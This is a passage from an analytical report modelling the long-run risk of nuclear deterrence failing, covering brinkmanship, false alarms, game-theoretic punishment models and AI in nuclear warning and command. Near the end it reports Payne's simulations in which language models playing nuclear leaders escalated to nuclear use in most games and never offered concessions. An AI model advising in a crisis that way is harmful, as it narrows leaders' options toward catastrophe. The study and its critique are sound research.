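All these statistical results need some caution, and the exact size of any effect deserves little weight, because estimates can change greatly with the method used. Earlier work had suggested that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war with each other than other pairs of states. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, used what they considered more appropriate methods and found no significant difference. Wars between nuclear-armed states are so rare, however, that this finding doesn't rule out a large effect.

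How long peace lasts after wars is another kind of evidence, but it can't by itself show that former enemies learn to avoid fighting. The risk of renewed war could fall with each year of peace even if nobody learned anything. Suppose half of all peace settlements are fragile, with a 10 per cent chance of collapse each year, and half are solid, with a 1 per cent chance. The average risk of collapse is 5.5 per cent in the first year. After twenty years, most of the fragile settlements have collapsed, so the average risk among the survivors is about 2.2 per cent, even though no individual settlement has become safer. A researcher who saw only the combined figures might conclude that peace strengthens with age, and wrongly reassure two governments whose settlement is still fragile.

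The long American–Soviet peace is ambiguous in the same way, and there are too few other nuclear rivalries to compare it with.

### Risks that come with each change

A constant yearly rate suits state risks, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts. For example, an asteroid is more likely to have struck by 2030 than by 2029. Step risks come from making a transition and don't generally depend on how long it takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* credits this distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in his book *Superintelligence*.

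A state hazard is a reason to leave the dangerous situation soon. A step hazard gives no general reason to hurry or delay, as the EA Forum entry points out, and the right choice depends on the particular risk.

Deterrence involves both. Two rivals with settled arsenals face a state hazard from false alarms and crises, and whenever one of them deploys a new weapon or warning system, it may add a step. The clearest evidence comes from the spread of nuclear weapons. Researchers writing for the Rising Powers Initiative found that the closer a state gets to acquiring nuclear weapons, the more likely others are to attack it, especially over territory. Once it has them, the risk drops sharply, though not below the risk for states that never tried. The risk rises beforehand because rivals with a grievance see that they are losing their advantage and have a reason to settle the matter by force while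 they still can. An average over the whole period would understate the danger just before the state gets the bomb and overstate it afterwards.

Some steps are still worth taking if the rivalry lasts long enough. Suppose that moving missiles onto submarines would cut the state hazard from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent a year but carried a one-off risk of 2 per cent, because a rival might attack before the submarines were ready. The lower hazard would take about twenty years to offset that initial risk. A government that expected the rivalry to end within ten years would do better not to move the missiles.

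Steps that reduce the risk can also be undone. Wallace and his co-authors worried about missiles with short flight times and urged the superpowers to dismantle them. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to scrap all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States left the treaty in 2019. If short flight times raise the risk, the treaty lowered it and the US withdrawal may have raised it again. An average of earlier years could not have accounted for either decision.

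If steps come at a steady pace, their risk can be folded into a yearly rate. Suppose the state hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and ten technical changes are spread over a century, each with a 2 per cent chance of causing a breakdown. The chance of breakdown over the century is about 26 per cent, the same as at a constant hazard of 0.3 per cent a year. If the same ten changes arrived within a single decade, the chance of breakdown in that decade would be 19 per cent, but a forecaster who relied on the old average would expect 3 per cent.

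Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical in which something like this happens on a larger scale, with the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. Those discoveries include jet aircraft, radar, stealth, satellite reconnaissance, unmanned drones and the atomic bomb. AI may not speed up research that much, but a much smaller acceleration would be enough to make past averages unreliable.

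Compressing the changes into a shorter period doesn't by itself increase their total risk. In the example, the ten steps carry the same combined risk in a decade as in a century, and the world spends fewer years exposed to the state hazard before they are over. But states may need the time between changes to learn. Suppose that every major change resets the annual hazard to 1 per cent, after which it falls by a fifth each year as governments get used to the new situation. With a single change, this is Garwin's case, and the risk for all time is 4.9 per cent. With a new change every ten years, the hazard keeps returning to 1 per cent, and the cumulative chance of breakdown passes one half in the 153rd year. With a change every five years, it does so in the 103rd. With a change every year, it does so in the 69th, because the hazard stays at 1 per cent, as it would if states learned nothing.

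## How deterrence itself produces risk

Much of the hazard comes from governments' choices, and deterrence gives them reasons to take risks. They may deliberately raise the risk of war to make a rival back down. They may also punish an innocent rival because they can't see clearly what it did. If deterrence always requires at least some fixed amount of this risk, the hazard can't fall below that amount, and deterrence will eventually fail.

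### Threats that leave something to chance

When two states can each destroy the other even after being struck first, neither can easily threaten nuclear war over a lesser quarrel, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a government can instead threaten to create a risk of a war that it would never choose to start.

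Schelling imagines two people in a rowing boat. If one says he will drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him. But if he rocks the boat, it may tip over whether he wants it to or not, so the threat becomes believable. Governments use the same tactic when they deliberately create a recognisable risk of war that they don't completely control, which Schelling calls brinkmanship. He compares the brink to a curved slope, where anyone who steps out may slip and each further step makes slipping more likely.

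The ideal tool for threatening a rival would be a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known chance of setting off total war, and that nobody can stop until the rival gives in. If the risk were 1 per cent a week, the total chance of war would be 3.9 per cent if the rival took four weeks to comply and 41 per cent if it held out for a year. The risk therefore has to be small enough for the threatening side to bear while the rival decides.

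Real governments have no such box, but Schelling thought that limited war could serve the same purpose. He compared Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires. Each wire had some daily chance of setting off a general war, and the chance rose with each wire the enemy crossed.

Deterrence does not have to make an ordinary year dangerous. When a threat is meant to stop a rival from doing something, such as invading, the danger need not begin unless the rival does it. A threat meant to make a rival do something, such as withdraw its troops, often has to create danger from the start.

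The trouble is that threats can go off by mistake. A dog that bites trespassers may also bite people who are only walking past. Schelling supposes that if the dog bites a trespasser with probability π, it bites an innocent person with probability aπ, where a is a fixed fraction. A fiercer dog then deters more trespassers and bites more innocent people. If compliance is worth 1 to the side making the threat, and carrying the threat out would cost that side Y, the threat is worth making only if

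aπ(1 + Y) < 1

When the chance of a mistaken punishment, aπ, is 0.2 per cent, the threat is worth making if Y is below 499. At 2 per cent, Y has to be below 49. A government can therefore sensibly accept some risk of disaster, but less as the disaster gets worse.

Fear of being attacked can multiply a small risk. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) describes a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling asked whether rational calculation alone could produce this spiral. For illustration, suppose that each of two states has a 0.5 per cent chance of striking first for reasons of its own, and that fear adds half the chance each state sees of the other striking. Each state's chance x, in per cent, then satisfies x = 0.5 + x/2, which gives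 1 per cent. If fear adds nine-tenths, the chance is 5 per cent.

### Contests of resolve

*Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) treats a nuclear crisis as an auction in which states bid by accepting risk. Each side can quit or hang on a little longer at somewhat greater risk. The crisis ends when one side finds the danger too high, or when events slip out of control and neither side wins.

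Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. Suppose prevailing is worth W, backing down costs A and a nuclear strike costs D. Running a risk r in order to prevail has an expected value of (1 − r)W − rD, while quitting has a value of −A. The two are equal when r is

R = (W + A)/(W + D)

If the value of winning (W) and the harm from losing (A) are both 5, and the harm from nuclear war (D) is 995, resolve is 1 per cent. Resolve rises with W and A and falls as D increases.

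If both states know which of them is more resolute, there is no crisis, because the less resolute state knows it would eventually have to give in and does so before either has run any risk. Crises happen only when the balance of resolve is uncertain and each side thinks it may outlast the other. Suppose one state would accept a 2 per cent risk and the other 5 per cent, but each believes it is the more resolute. They may then raise the risk to about 2 per cent before the first state backs down. If such a crisis began in 2 per cent of years, it would add about 0.04 per cent to the yearly hazard, which alone would give a half-life of about 1,700 years.

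This source of risk would disappear if rivals could learn each other's resolve permanently, but that seems unlikely because resolve depends on what is at stake in each dispute and who is in charge. McDermott and co-authors stress that leaders differ in their tolerance of risk, emotional self-control and resilience. After learning one rival leader's resolve, a government would have to start again with the next.

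Because states choose how much risk to run, they can respond to a safety measure by running more, which offsets part of its benefit. In the example above, a defence that halved the expected damage from a nuclear strike would raise resolve from 1 to 2 per cent. Powell concluded that an American missile defence would probably make a nuclear attack on the United States more likely unless the defence was extremely effective, since the country would press its interests harder in a crisis. American leaders could choose to accept this greater danger even if they judged the defence's effectiveness correctly.

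Powell argues that a leader can hate raising the risk and still hate backing down more. He is replying to critics who take brinkmanship to mean that leaders are eager for risk, which few are. He cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis believed nuclear war could come without anyone coldly deciding on it, accepted some risk of it, and deliberately used that risk to limit the Soviet Union's options.

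One well-documented crisis doesn't establish that all nuclear crises work this way. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) treats brinkmanship as one of four models, each suited to different circumstances. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) revised brinkmanship theory because earlier versions gave military strength almost no role. In its model, bringing more force to bear also makes the crisis more dangerous, so a challenger that expects the defender to be more resolute holds some force back.

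### Punishing false alarms

A watchdog bites passers-by because it can't tell them from trespassers. Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, whose members agree to limit their output to keep prices high. Each member could earn more by secretly selling extra. If members see only the market price, they can't tell whether a fall was caused by cheating or by weak demand.

In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter showed how such a cartel could hold together by answering low prices with a temporary price war. Nobody cheats, because cheating would make a price war more likely. Price wars still break out whenever demand falls far enough. The members must fight them even though nobody has cheated, because always forgiving low prices would invite cheating. *A dynamic theory of war and peace* (Yared 2010) applies the same reasoning to relations between countries.

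A simplified example shows how much risk this creates. One state has promised not to build a weapon, and a rival is watching it. The state gains g if it cheats and loses L if the rival punishes it. A bad signal, such as a suspicious satellite picture, appears with probability d if the state cheats and f if it complies. After a bad signal, the rival punishes the state with probability q.

If the state cheats, it can expect g − dqL. If it complies, it can expect −fqL, since it may suffer punishment for a false alarm. Complying is at least as good when

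q ≥ g/((d − f)L)

When this condition holds the state doesn't cheat, so every bad signal is a false alarm and every punishment falls on a state that kept its promise. If the punishment is a war that ends the regime, the hazard is qf. With L at 100 and q at the lowest value that deters, the results are:

| Gain from cheating | Bad signal after cheating | Bad signal after compliance | Punishment after a bad signal | Hazard per period | Half-life |
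|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 2% | 0.2% | 346 periods |
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 1.1% | 0.01% | About 6,200 periods |
| 10 | 60% | 10% | 20% | 2% | 34 periods |

Better detection makes the regime last about eighteen times as long, while a greater temptation to cheat cuts its half-life to a tenth.

Putting the lowest q into qf gives a hazard of

(g/L) × 1/(d/f − 1)

so the quality of a signal depends on the ratio of d to f. A rival can often improve this ratio by acting only on the clearest evidence. Suppose it ignores all but the strongest signals, which appear 30 per cent of the time after cheating and 1 per cent of the time after compliance. It now misses more cheating and has to punish 3.4 per cent of bad signals instead of 2 per cent, but the hazard falls from 0.2 to 0.034 per cent.

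Harsher punishment makes breakdown rarer but doesn't reduce the average loss per period. With the signals in the first row, raising L from 100 to 1,000 lets the rival punish a tenth as often, so the hazard falls to 0.02 per cent. But each breakdown is ten times worse, so the complying state still loses an average of 0.2 per period. Nuclear deterrence similarly carries a very small chance of an enormous loss.

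Schelling's account suggests how a bad signal could create a 2 per cent chance of war. The rival responds by putting its forces on alert or moving ships, and these steps might escalate out of control about one time in fifty. This explanation is more realistic than one in which a cabinet decides at random whether to start a war, which no cabinet would do.

Leaving punishment to chance also avoids the problem of forgiveness. If deterrence is working, the rival can infer that the bad signal was a false alarm, so it has good reason to forgive. But if both sides expect forgiveness, the threat no longer deters. Yared acknowledges a version of this problem in his model. If the two countries could always renegotiate once punishment was due, the only arrangement to survive would be permanent war.

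### When peace depends on war

In Yared's model, an aggressive country seeks concessions from a peaceful one. In every period, the aggressive country either goes to war or waits to see whether the peaceful country makes a concession. Sometimes the peaceful country can't, perhaps because of opposition at home, but the aggressive country can't tell whether it is unable or unwilling. The peaceful country can't bind itself to make concessions once the threat of war has passed, and the aggressive country can't bind itself to stay peaceful after receiving them.

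An aggressive country and a peaceful one would both be better off if the peaceful country made regular payments than if they went to war. Yet Yared proves that whenever there is peace, there must be some chance of war later. If war could never follow, the peaceful country would always claim that it couldn't pay, so the aggressive country would get nothing from peace and would prefer to fight.

After a first missed payment, the aggressive country demands more instead of going to war, because war would hurt both sides and a larger demand hurts only its rival. Suppose first that payments can be any size. The aggressive country then asks for a basic payment plus whatever its rival has missed, with interest. If the basic payment is 1 and each side values the next period at 90 per cent of the current one, the demand rises to 2.1 after one missed payment and 3.3 after two. A successful payment brings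 it back to 1. After enough missed payments in a row, the demand is so large that only the threat of war can make the peaceful country pay it.

A regime like this can have a long peace and still have a hazard floor. Suppose three missed payments in a row lead to war, and each payment has a 10 per cent chance of failing through no fault of the payer. War can happen only in a period that follows two failures in a row, but any three consecutive periods have at least a 0.1 per cent chance of three failures. War is certain eventually, and it comes after about 1,100 periods on average.

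Yared illustrates the model with the Barbary States of North Africa, which demanded tribute from the United States in exchange for safe passage through the Mediterranean. The Americans missed payments, partly because their budget was small and Congress resisted. The ruler of Tripoli raised his demands, and war followed from 1801 to 1805. Peace returned with some of the debt forgiven, but the Americans missed more payments. The United States won a second war in 1815, which ended the tribute system.

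Permanent war is unavoidable in the long run if the peaceful country loses no more from a period of war than the largest possible concession divided by β, the value both sides put on the next period relative to this one. Suppose β is 0.95 and the largest concession is 10, so the threshold is about 10.5. If the peaceful country loses 8 in a period of war, a temporary war is too mild a punishment to make it grant the largest concessions. The aggressive country must eventually threaten permanent war, and some run of bad luck will force it to carry out that threat. If the loss is 15, temporary wars are painful enough, and the two countries can alternate between war and peace for ever. They may still end in permanent war, but the model does not require it.

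Forgetting can help too. If the aggressive country sometimes gets a new government that doesn't remember past failures, demands start afresh and the two countries avoid permanent war. But this weakens discipline, because the peaceful country has less to fear from not paying.

Better information has a mixed effect in this model. If the aggressive country received a detailed clue about why each payment failed, it could avoid many mistaken wars. But it would then punish only the most suspicious cases, and as severely as possible, so every war would be permanent.

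Yared's result applies only loosely to nuclear deterrence. His aggressive country is extorting payments, whereas nuclear rivals mostly want each other to refrain from attack. Both countries in his model can also bargain again after a temporary war, which might not be possible after an all-out nuclear war. Most importantly, war is needed in his model because the aggressive country can't see whether its rival is able to pay. If it could, and both countries were patient enough, the threat of permanent war could keep the peace without being carried out.

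### Leaders who misjudge their rival

Deterrence can also fail because one leader misjudges how the other will respond, even without a false alarm or a deliberate gamble. In *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, Kugler and Zagare (1990) tried to find when this would happen. They were arguing against the classical view that two well-armed rivals are very safe from nuclear war because it would be so destructive.

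In their model, each of two equally strong states can accept the status quo or challenge it. Each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst):

| | Second state accepts | Second state challenges |
|---|---|---|
| First state accepts | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First state challenges | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If each state looks only one move ahead, it does better to challenge, whatever the other does. But Kugler and Zagare use a method in which players consider the whole series of moves and countermoves that would follow. A state that looks ahead this way sees that its rival would resist and that both would end up with 2 instead of 3, so neither challenges and deterrence holds. The political scientist Steven Brams and the economist Donald Wittman developed the method, and the mathematician Marc Kilgour later extended it.

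Now suppose the second state's leader is inclined to take risks, which in this model means he overestimates his own strength. He believes the first state would rather give in than fight, so he challenges it. The first state resists, and neither expected the war that follows. Between equals, such a war happens only if the leader is both dissatisfied and inclined to take risks, and the opponent isn't so cautious that it gives in.

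Kugler and Zagare call the long-term stability of deterrence "tenuous" because a leader dissatisfied and reckless enough to start a war can appear at any time. Suppose each of two equal rivals changes its leader every eight years, and one new leader in fifty is of this kind. The chance of war is then about 0.5 per cent a year, which gives deterrence a half-life of about 140 years. These rates are illustrative, and nobody knows how common such leaders are.

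Their evidence comes mostly from before the nuclear age, when about half of the recorded cases where one major power caught up with another led to a major war. They assume that leaders still weigh gains and losses in the same way, even though nuclear war would be far more destructive. The classical view rejects that assumption. The peaceful record since 1945 can't show which view is right, because a lack of reckless leaders would explain it as well as the fear of nuclear war would.

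In Kugler and Zagare's model, however, a risk-taking leader who is satisfied with the status quo has no reason to challenge it. They therefore recommend political reconciliation over further competition in weapons. If rivals permanently settled their main quarrels, the risk from this source could disappear even while the weapons remained, so the model doesn't imply a permanent hazard floor.

### Whether deterrence needs some risk

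If a threat works only because it might get out of control, making the weapons perfectly safe might make them useless. Sanaei found some evidence for this by estimating the chance that different states' nuclear weapons would be used without their leaders' permission and comparing it with records of international disputes. States with a higher risk appeared to deter better, though their leaders were more cautious once deterrence had failed. The evidence is weak because the measure of risk is a simple index and few states have nuclear weapons.

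More risk can also weaken deterrence. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025) models a conventional war that may turn nuclear by accident at any moment. A higher risk of this makes war worse for both sides. That helps to deter an attack, but the defender may also prefer to give in rather than fight, and an attacker who expects this is harder to deter.

In Schram's model, the accidental risk builds up for as long as the fighting lasts. Let n be the rate at which the war turns nuclear, p the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, and α a number that sets how quickly such wars end. The chance that the war turns nuclear is

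n / (n + α/(p(1 − p)))

With n at 1 per cent a month and α at 0.1, the nuclear risk is about 2.4 per cent when the two sides are evenly matched and 0.9 per cent when the defender has a nine-in-ten chance of winning, because the lopsided war ends sooner. A state can lower the risk by being strong enough to win quickly. *Threading the Needle* (2025) also argues that states can pressure a nuclear-armed rival with limited conventional operations that are likely to succeed and unlikely to escalate. A government that can do this has less need to frighten its rival with the prospect of the conflict getting out of control.

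Even when deterrence depends on the fear of losing control, the rival only has to believe that this danger would arise if it attacked, so brinkmanship doesn't require a risk every year. It creates a minimum annual risk only if crises keep happening or if the systems behind the threat can be triggered without an attack.

Imperfect detection is a stronger reason to expect a floor on the hazard. In the worked example, the hazard is above zero whenever f is above zero. One objection is that a state with perfect detection never has to punish the innocent. If f is zero, the threat of punishment deters cheating and nobody ever carries it out.

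Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a general result that supports this reply. In any equilibrium of a repeated game, a player's average gain from cheating can be no larger than

√(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance)

where δ measures patience and the variance is that of the player's payoffs when everyone follows the agreed strategies. Payoffs must vary somewhat, because rewards and punishments have to depend on the signals. But the better the signals, the less variation is necessary. For a signal that is either good or bad, detectability is (d − f)²/(f(1 − f)). This is 2.8 for the weaker signals in the worked example and 80 for the better ones, so the minimum variance is about 29 times smaller with the better signals. As detection approaches perfection, the minimum approaches zero.

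Real governments never detect cheating perfectly, so deterrence of this kind probably carries some hazard. Whether that hazard has a floor depends on whether detection can keep improving. If governments could cut the weaker signals' false-alarm rate by a fifth each year without missing more cheating, the yearly hazards would have a finite sum, and the chance of there ever being a mistaken punishment would be about 0.9 per cent. If f could never fall below some positive level, the hazard would have a floor again, provided that the temptation to cheat stayed as strong and punishment became no harsher.

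There are good reasons to expect such a limit. Requiring three independent bad signals would cut the hazard from 0.2 to about 0.005 per cent, but if a shared flaw made all three wrong together 1 per cent of the time, the hazard would still be about 0.05 per cent. Rivals also have an incentive to hide what they are doing, which lowers d. Schelling warned that reducing the risk of false alarms below a certain level may create greater dangers. For example, a government may become so reluctant to believe a warning that it ignores a real attack.

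The limit varies greatly between acts. A government can hardly miss an invasion by tanks, but it may struggle to tell who carried out a cyberattack or how far a rival's secret AI project has progressed.

False alarms can continue indefinitely without causing a disaster if the punishments are small. In the worked example, with a gain of 1 and the weaker signals, a punishment of 10 would deter as well as one of 100. The rival would have to punish 20 per cent of bad signals, and the complying state would be punished by mistake in 2 per cent of periods, but each punishment might be only a trade sanction or the expulsion of some diplomats. Mild punishments don't deter cheating when the gain from it is large. With these signals, even if the rival punished every bad one, the punishment would have to be at least twice as large as the gain. Expelling a few diplomats would not deter a state that expected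 to win a war or dominate its rivals by cheating.

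## Nuclear deterrence when AI enters warning, command and detection

Nuclear deterrence can break down in a crisis or because of a false alarm. Leaving aside a deliberate attack out of the blue, the yearly chance of nuclear war is roughly

(crises per year × chance that a crisis leads to nuclear war) + (false alarms per year × chance that leaders act on one)

Suppose a crisis occurs in 2 per cent of years and has a 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war. Suppose also that a serious false alarm occurs once in ten years and has a 1 per cent chance of provoking a launch. Crises and false alarms then each contribute 0.1 per cent a year, and the total risk of 0.2 per cent gives deterrence a half-life of about 350 years. If AI halved all four numbers, the half-life would be about 1,400 years; if it doubled them, about 86 years. The period without nuclear war since 1949 is too short to tell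 these cases apart.

AI is unlikely to move all four numbers the same way:

| Use of AI | What it changes | Direction | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing warning data | Number of false alarms; chance of acting on one | Fewer alarms, but leaders may trust each one more | Beginning; extent not public |
| Planning and advice | Chance that a crisis escalates | Either way | In use in conventional war; wider nuclear use planned |
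| Defending nuclear networks | Number of false alarms; unauthorized use | Down | Under way in the United States |
| Tracking submarines and mobile missiles | Chance that a crisis escalates | Mostly up | Conjecture, at least for a decisive breakthrough |
| Automated launch | Chance of acting on a false alarm | Up | Semi-automatic Soviet precedent; AI version hypothetical |
| Forged evidence | Number of crises and false alarms | Up | Convincing forgeries exist; a nuclear crisis caused by one is conjecture |
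| Hiding or detecting secret weapons programmes | Number of nuclear rivalries, and so of crises | Either way | Detection tools in use; AI help with weapons mostly conjecture |

### What armed forces use now

Governments publish little about AI in their nuclear forces, and outside experts give differing accounts of it. In an interview with War on the Rocks (2026), a defence magazine, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp said that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work on it continued, including on the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, but the department gave higher priority to intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. It had recently used AI for analysis and planning in its operations in Iran.

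The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian armed forces as racing to put AI into conventional and nuclear command systems. They aim to process more information faster and gain what the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage".

Both accounts could be right. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that AI already helps with intelligence, targeting and decision support, all of which influence how leaders interpret a warning or a rival's intentions. A president who reads an AI-written assessment of Russian troop movements is relying on AI in a nuclear crisis, even if the Pentagon has never bought any AI for its nuclear forces.

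### The case that AI lowers the hazard

Most warning work is explaining harmless events, and AI has plenty of those to learn from. A program could have compared the 1960 radar picture with the position of the moon, or noticed in 1979 that the reported attack matched an exercise. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) lists more accurate early warning among the main arguments for AI in nuclear systems, but adds that AI would help less against a rival with a small arsenal because there would be less data to process.

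AI could also give leaders more time to think. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, if leaders have ten minutes to decide and officers need ten on average to explain an alarm, there is a 37 per cent chance that leaders will have to decide before they get the explanation. A program that cut the officers' average to five minutes would lower that chance to 14 per cent.

Some supporters would go much further. A speaker in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* argued that AI tools suit every part of nuclear command, control and communications except the release of nuclear weapons without human supervision. For example, AI could search the system for weaknesses before an enemy found them, which would make false warnings and unauthorized launches less likely.

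There is a respectable argument even for automated retaliation. Leaders who fear that a first strike will kill them or cut their communications have a reason to launch as soon as a warning arrives. If they were confident that their forces would retaliate anyway, they could wait to see whether any bombs fell. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand". Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) recounts that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have called for an American version.

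This case is strongest on harmless alarms, because people have made such mistakes many times and AI has real examples to learn from. If AI removed nine-tenths of serious false alarms and leaders treated the rest as before, the hazard in the worked example would fall from 0.2 to 0.11 per cent a year, and the half-life would rise from about 350 to 630 years.

### The case that AI raises the hazard

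If AI made false alarms rarer, leaders would probably take the remaining alarms more seriously. Suppose a real attack would come once in a thousand years and a false alarm once every ten years. Only about 1 per cent of warnings would be genuine, so an officer would have good reason to doubt each one, as Petrov did in 1983. If AI made false alarms as rare as real attacks, half of all warnings would be genuine, and an officer in his position would be right to take a warning much more seriously. The risk from false alarms would stay the same if they became a hundred times rarer but leaders became a hundred times more likely to act on each one.

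That calculation assumes that people trust the system only as much as it deserves. They may trust it more, a tendency known as automation bias. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that the next officer in Petrov's position might accept the machine's warning without question. An AI system may be least reliable when reliability matters most, because it has no real attack to learn from. It might handle every familiar kind of alarm well and still fail on an unfamiliar one.

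Schwartz and Horowitz give two examples of automated systems failing badly outside nuclear weapons. Software caused two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market within minutes in the "flash crash" of 2010. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike can't be reversed, and humans may not have time to step in when a system fails at machine speed.

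AI may also shorten the time leaders have. If a faster conventional war left them five minutes instead of ten, the chance of running out of time in the earlier example would rise from 37 to 61 per cent. If AI halved both the time leaders had and the time officers needed, the chance would stay at 37 per cent. Governments might spend heavily on faster analysis and be no safer, because their rivals were speeding up too.

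Better tracking of weapons creates a different danger. Submarines and mobile missiles make a second strike possible because they are hard to find. If one side in a crisis thinks its rival can find its weapons, it has a reason to use them before it loses them. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses future AI that could make the oceans "transparent".

Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea, and a rival has a 20 per cent chance of locating each one at any moment. If the searches are independent, the chance of locating all four at once is only 0.16 per cent. But a new detection method might work on all of them. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the rival had secretly found such a method, the chance of locating all four would be at least about 5 per cent, and adding more submarines of the same kind would hardly help.

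Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that AI makes it cheap to search for such methods. They estimate that generating and testing a thousand new code-breaking algorithms would cost a few hundred dollars and take minutes, and they put identifying undersea vehicles in the same class of problem. That comparison seems to understate the difficulty of finding submarines, because testing a detection method requires recordings of real submarines, while anyone can check a solution to a code on a computer. In late 2025 they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but they warned that a country that made one would keep it secret.

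Forged evidence could cause more crises and false alarms. A fake video of a massacre or of a leader declaring war might start a confrontation, and false data in a hacked warning system might look like an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that terrorists or a hostile government might do this to start a war between their enemies. Generous and colleagues also consider attacks that nobody can confidently trace, which would weaken deterrence because an attacker might expect to escape punishment. Both problems raise the hazard in the earlier model of punishment under imperfect detection, because forged evidence makes a bad signal more likely when a state has complied, and untraceable attacks make one less likely when it has cheated.

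### Threats that a machine would carry out

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether handing the launch decision to a machine would make a nuclear threat more believable. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if it detects a NATO strike, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on.

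The first experiment took place in September 2023 with 800 members of the British public. On average, people who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the other version. They were also more willing to back down, and 20 per cent strongly opposed British participation in the NATO strikes, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent of each group supported the strikes.

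A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentence saying that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, because that sentence might have exaggerated the contrast. A third used the same milder wording with 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read both versions in random order because the sample was so small. All three experiments gave some evidence that automation makes threats more credible or more effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call that evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

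An MP answering a survey risks nothing by defying Putin. The scenario also said that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine existed, while a real government would have to wonder whether it did. The results are therefore better evidence that leaders might be tempted to automate a threat than that the threat would work.

Giving in to the temptation could be extremely dangerous. In the worked example, leaders act on one serious false alarm in a hundred. A machine that acted on every one would raise the false-alarm part of the hazard from 0.1 to 10 per cent a year. To be no more dangerous than the leaders it replaced, it would have to produce a serious false alarm no more than once in a thousand years on average. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 years of operation without a serious false alarm.

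A government might switch the machine on only during a crisis. Even then, a machine that launched on every alarm would add about 1 per cent a year to the hazard, based on Wallace and colleagues' figures for false alarms in lengthy crises. That is five times the whole hazard in the example. Perimeter was safer because it required signs of actual explosions and left the final decision to a person.

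### Language models in simulated crises

AI advisers might also affect how a crisis develops. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns across seven scenarios.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with a more extreme one. Only the side whose action was replaced knew that the escalation was accidental.

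At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, and after 18 per cent of those that crossed the threshold of tactical use. The nuclear-level actions seem to include alerts and threats as well as strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, so "de-escalation" meant only less aggression. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and accidents escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 the other two times.

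The 25 per cent figure comes from games between fictional states and does not estimate how real leaders would respond to nuclear threats. The states' profiles were loosely based on the Cold War around 1960, and the briefings described one leader as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk. Every game began in a crisis, so the results cannot show how often crises happen. The 268 actions came from only 21 games, so they amount to far fewer than 268 independent observations.

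The scoring is an even bigger problem. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded would usually lose territory, while real leaders also care about the people who would die. Some of the models' aggression may simply have been good strategy under these rules.

In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models, mostly because it showed restraint, but won six of eight when the scenario had a deadline. Its median peak of escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ended at 1,000. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. Still, a government that tested an AI adviser only in exercises without deadlines could misjudge how it would behave in a crisis.

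Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A model that only gives advice could still influence those decisions by leaving out options. No model in 21 games made a concession like Kennedy's compromise over the missiles in Turkey. The Arms Control Association similarly worries about leaders under pressure choosing from a list of options that an algorithm has drawn up.

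### Secret weapons programmes

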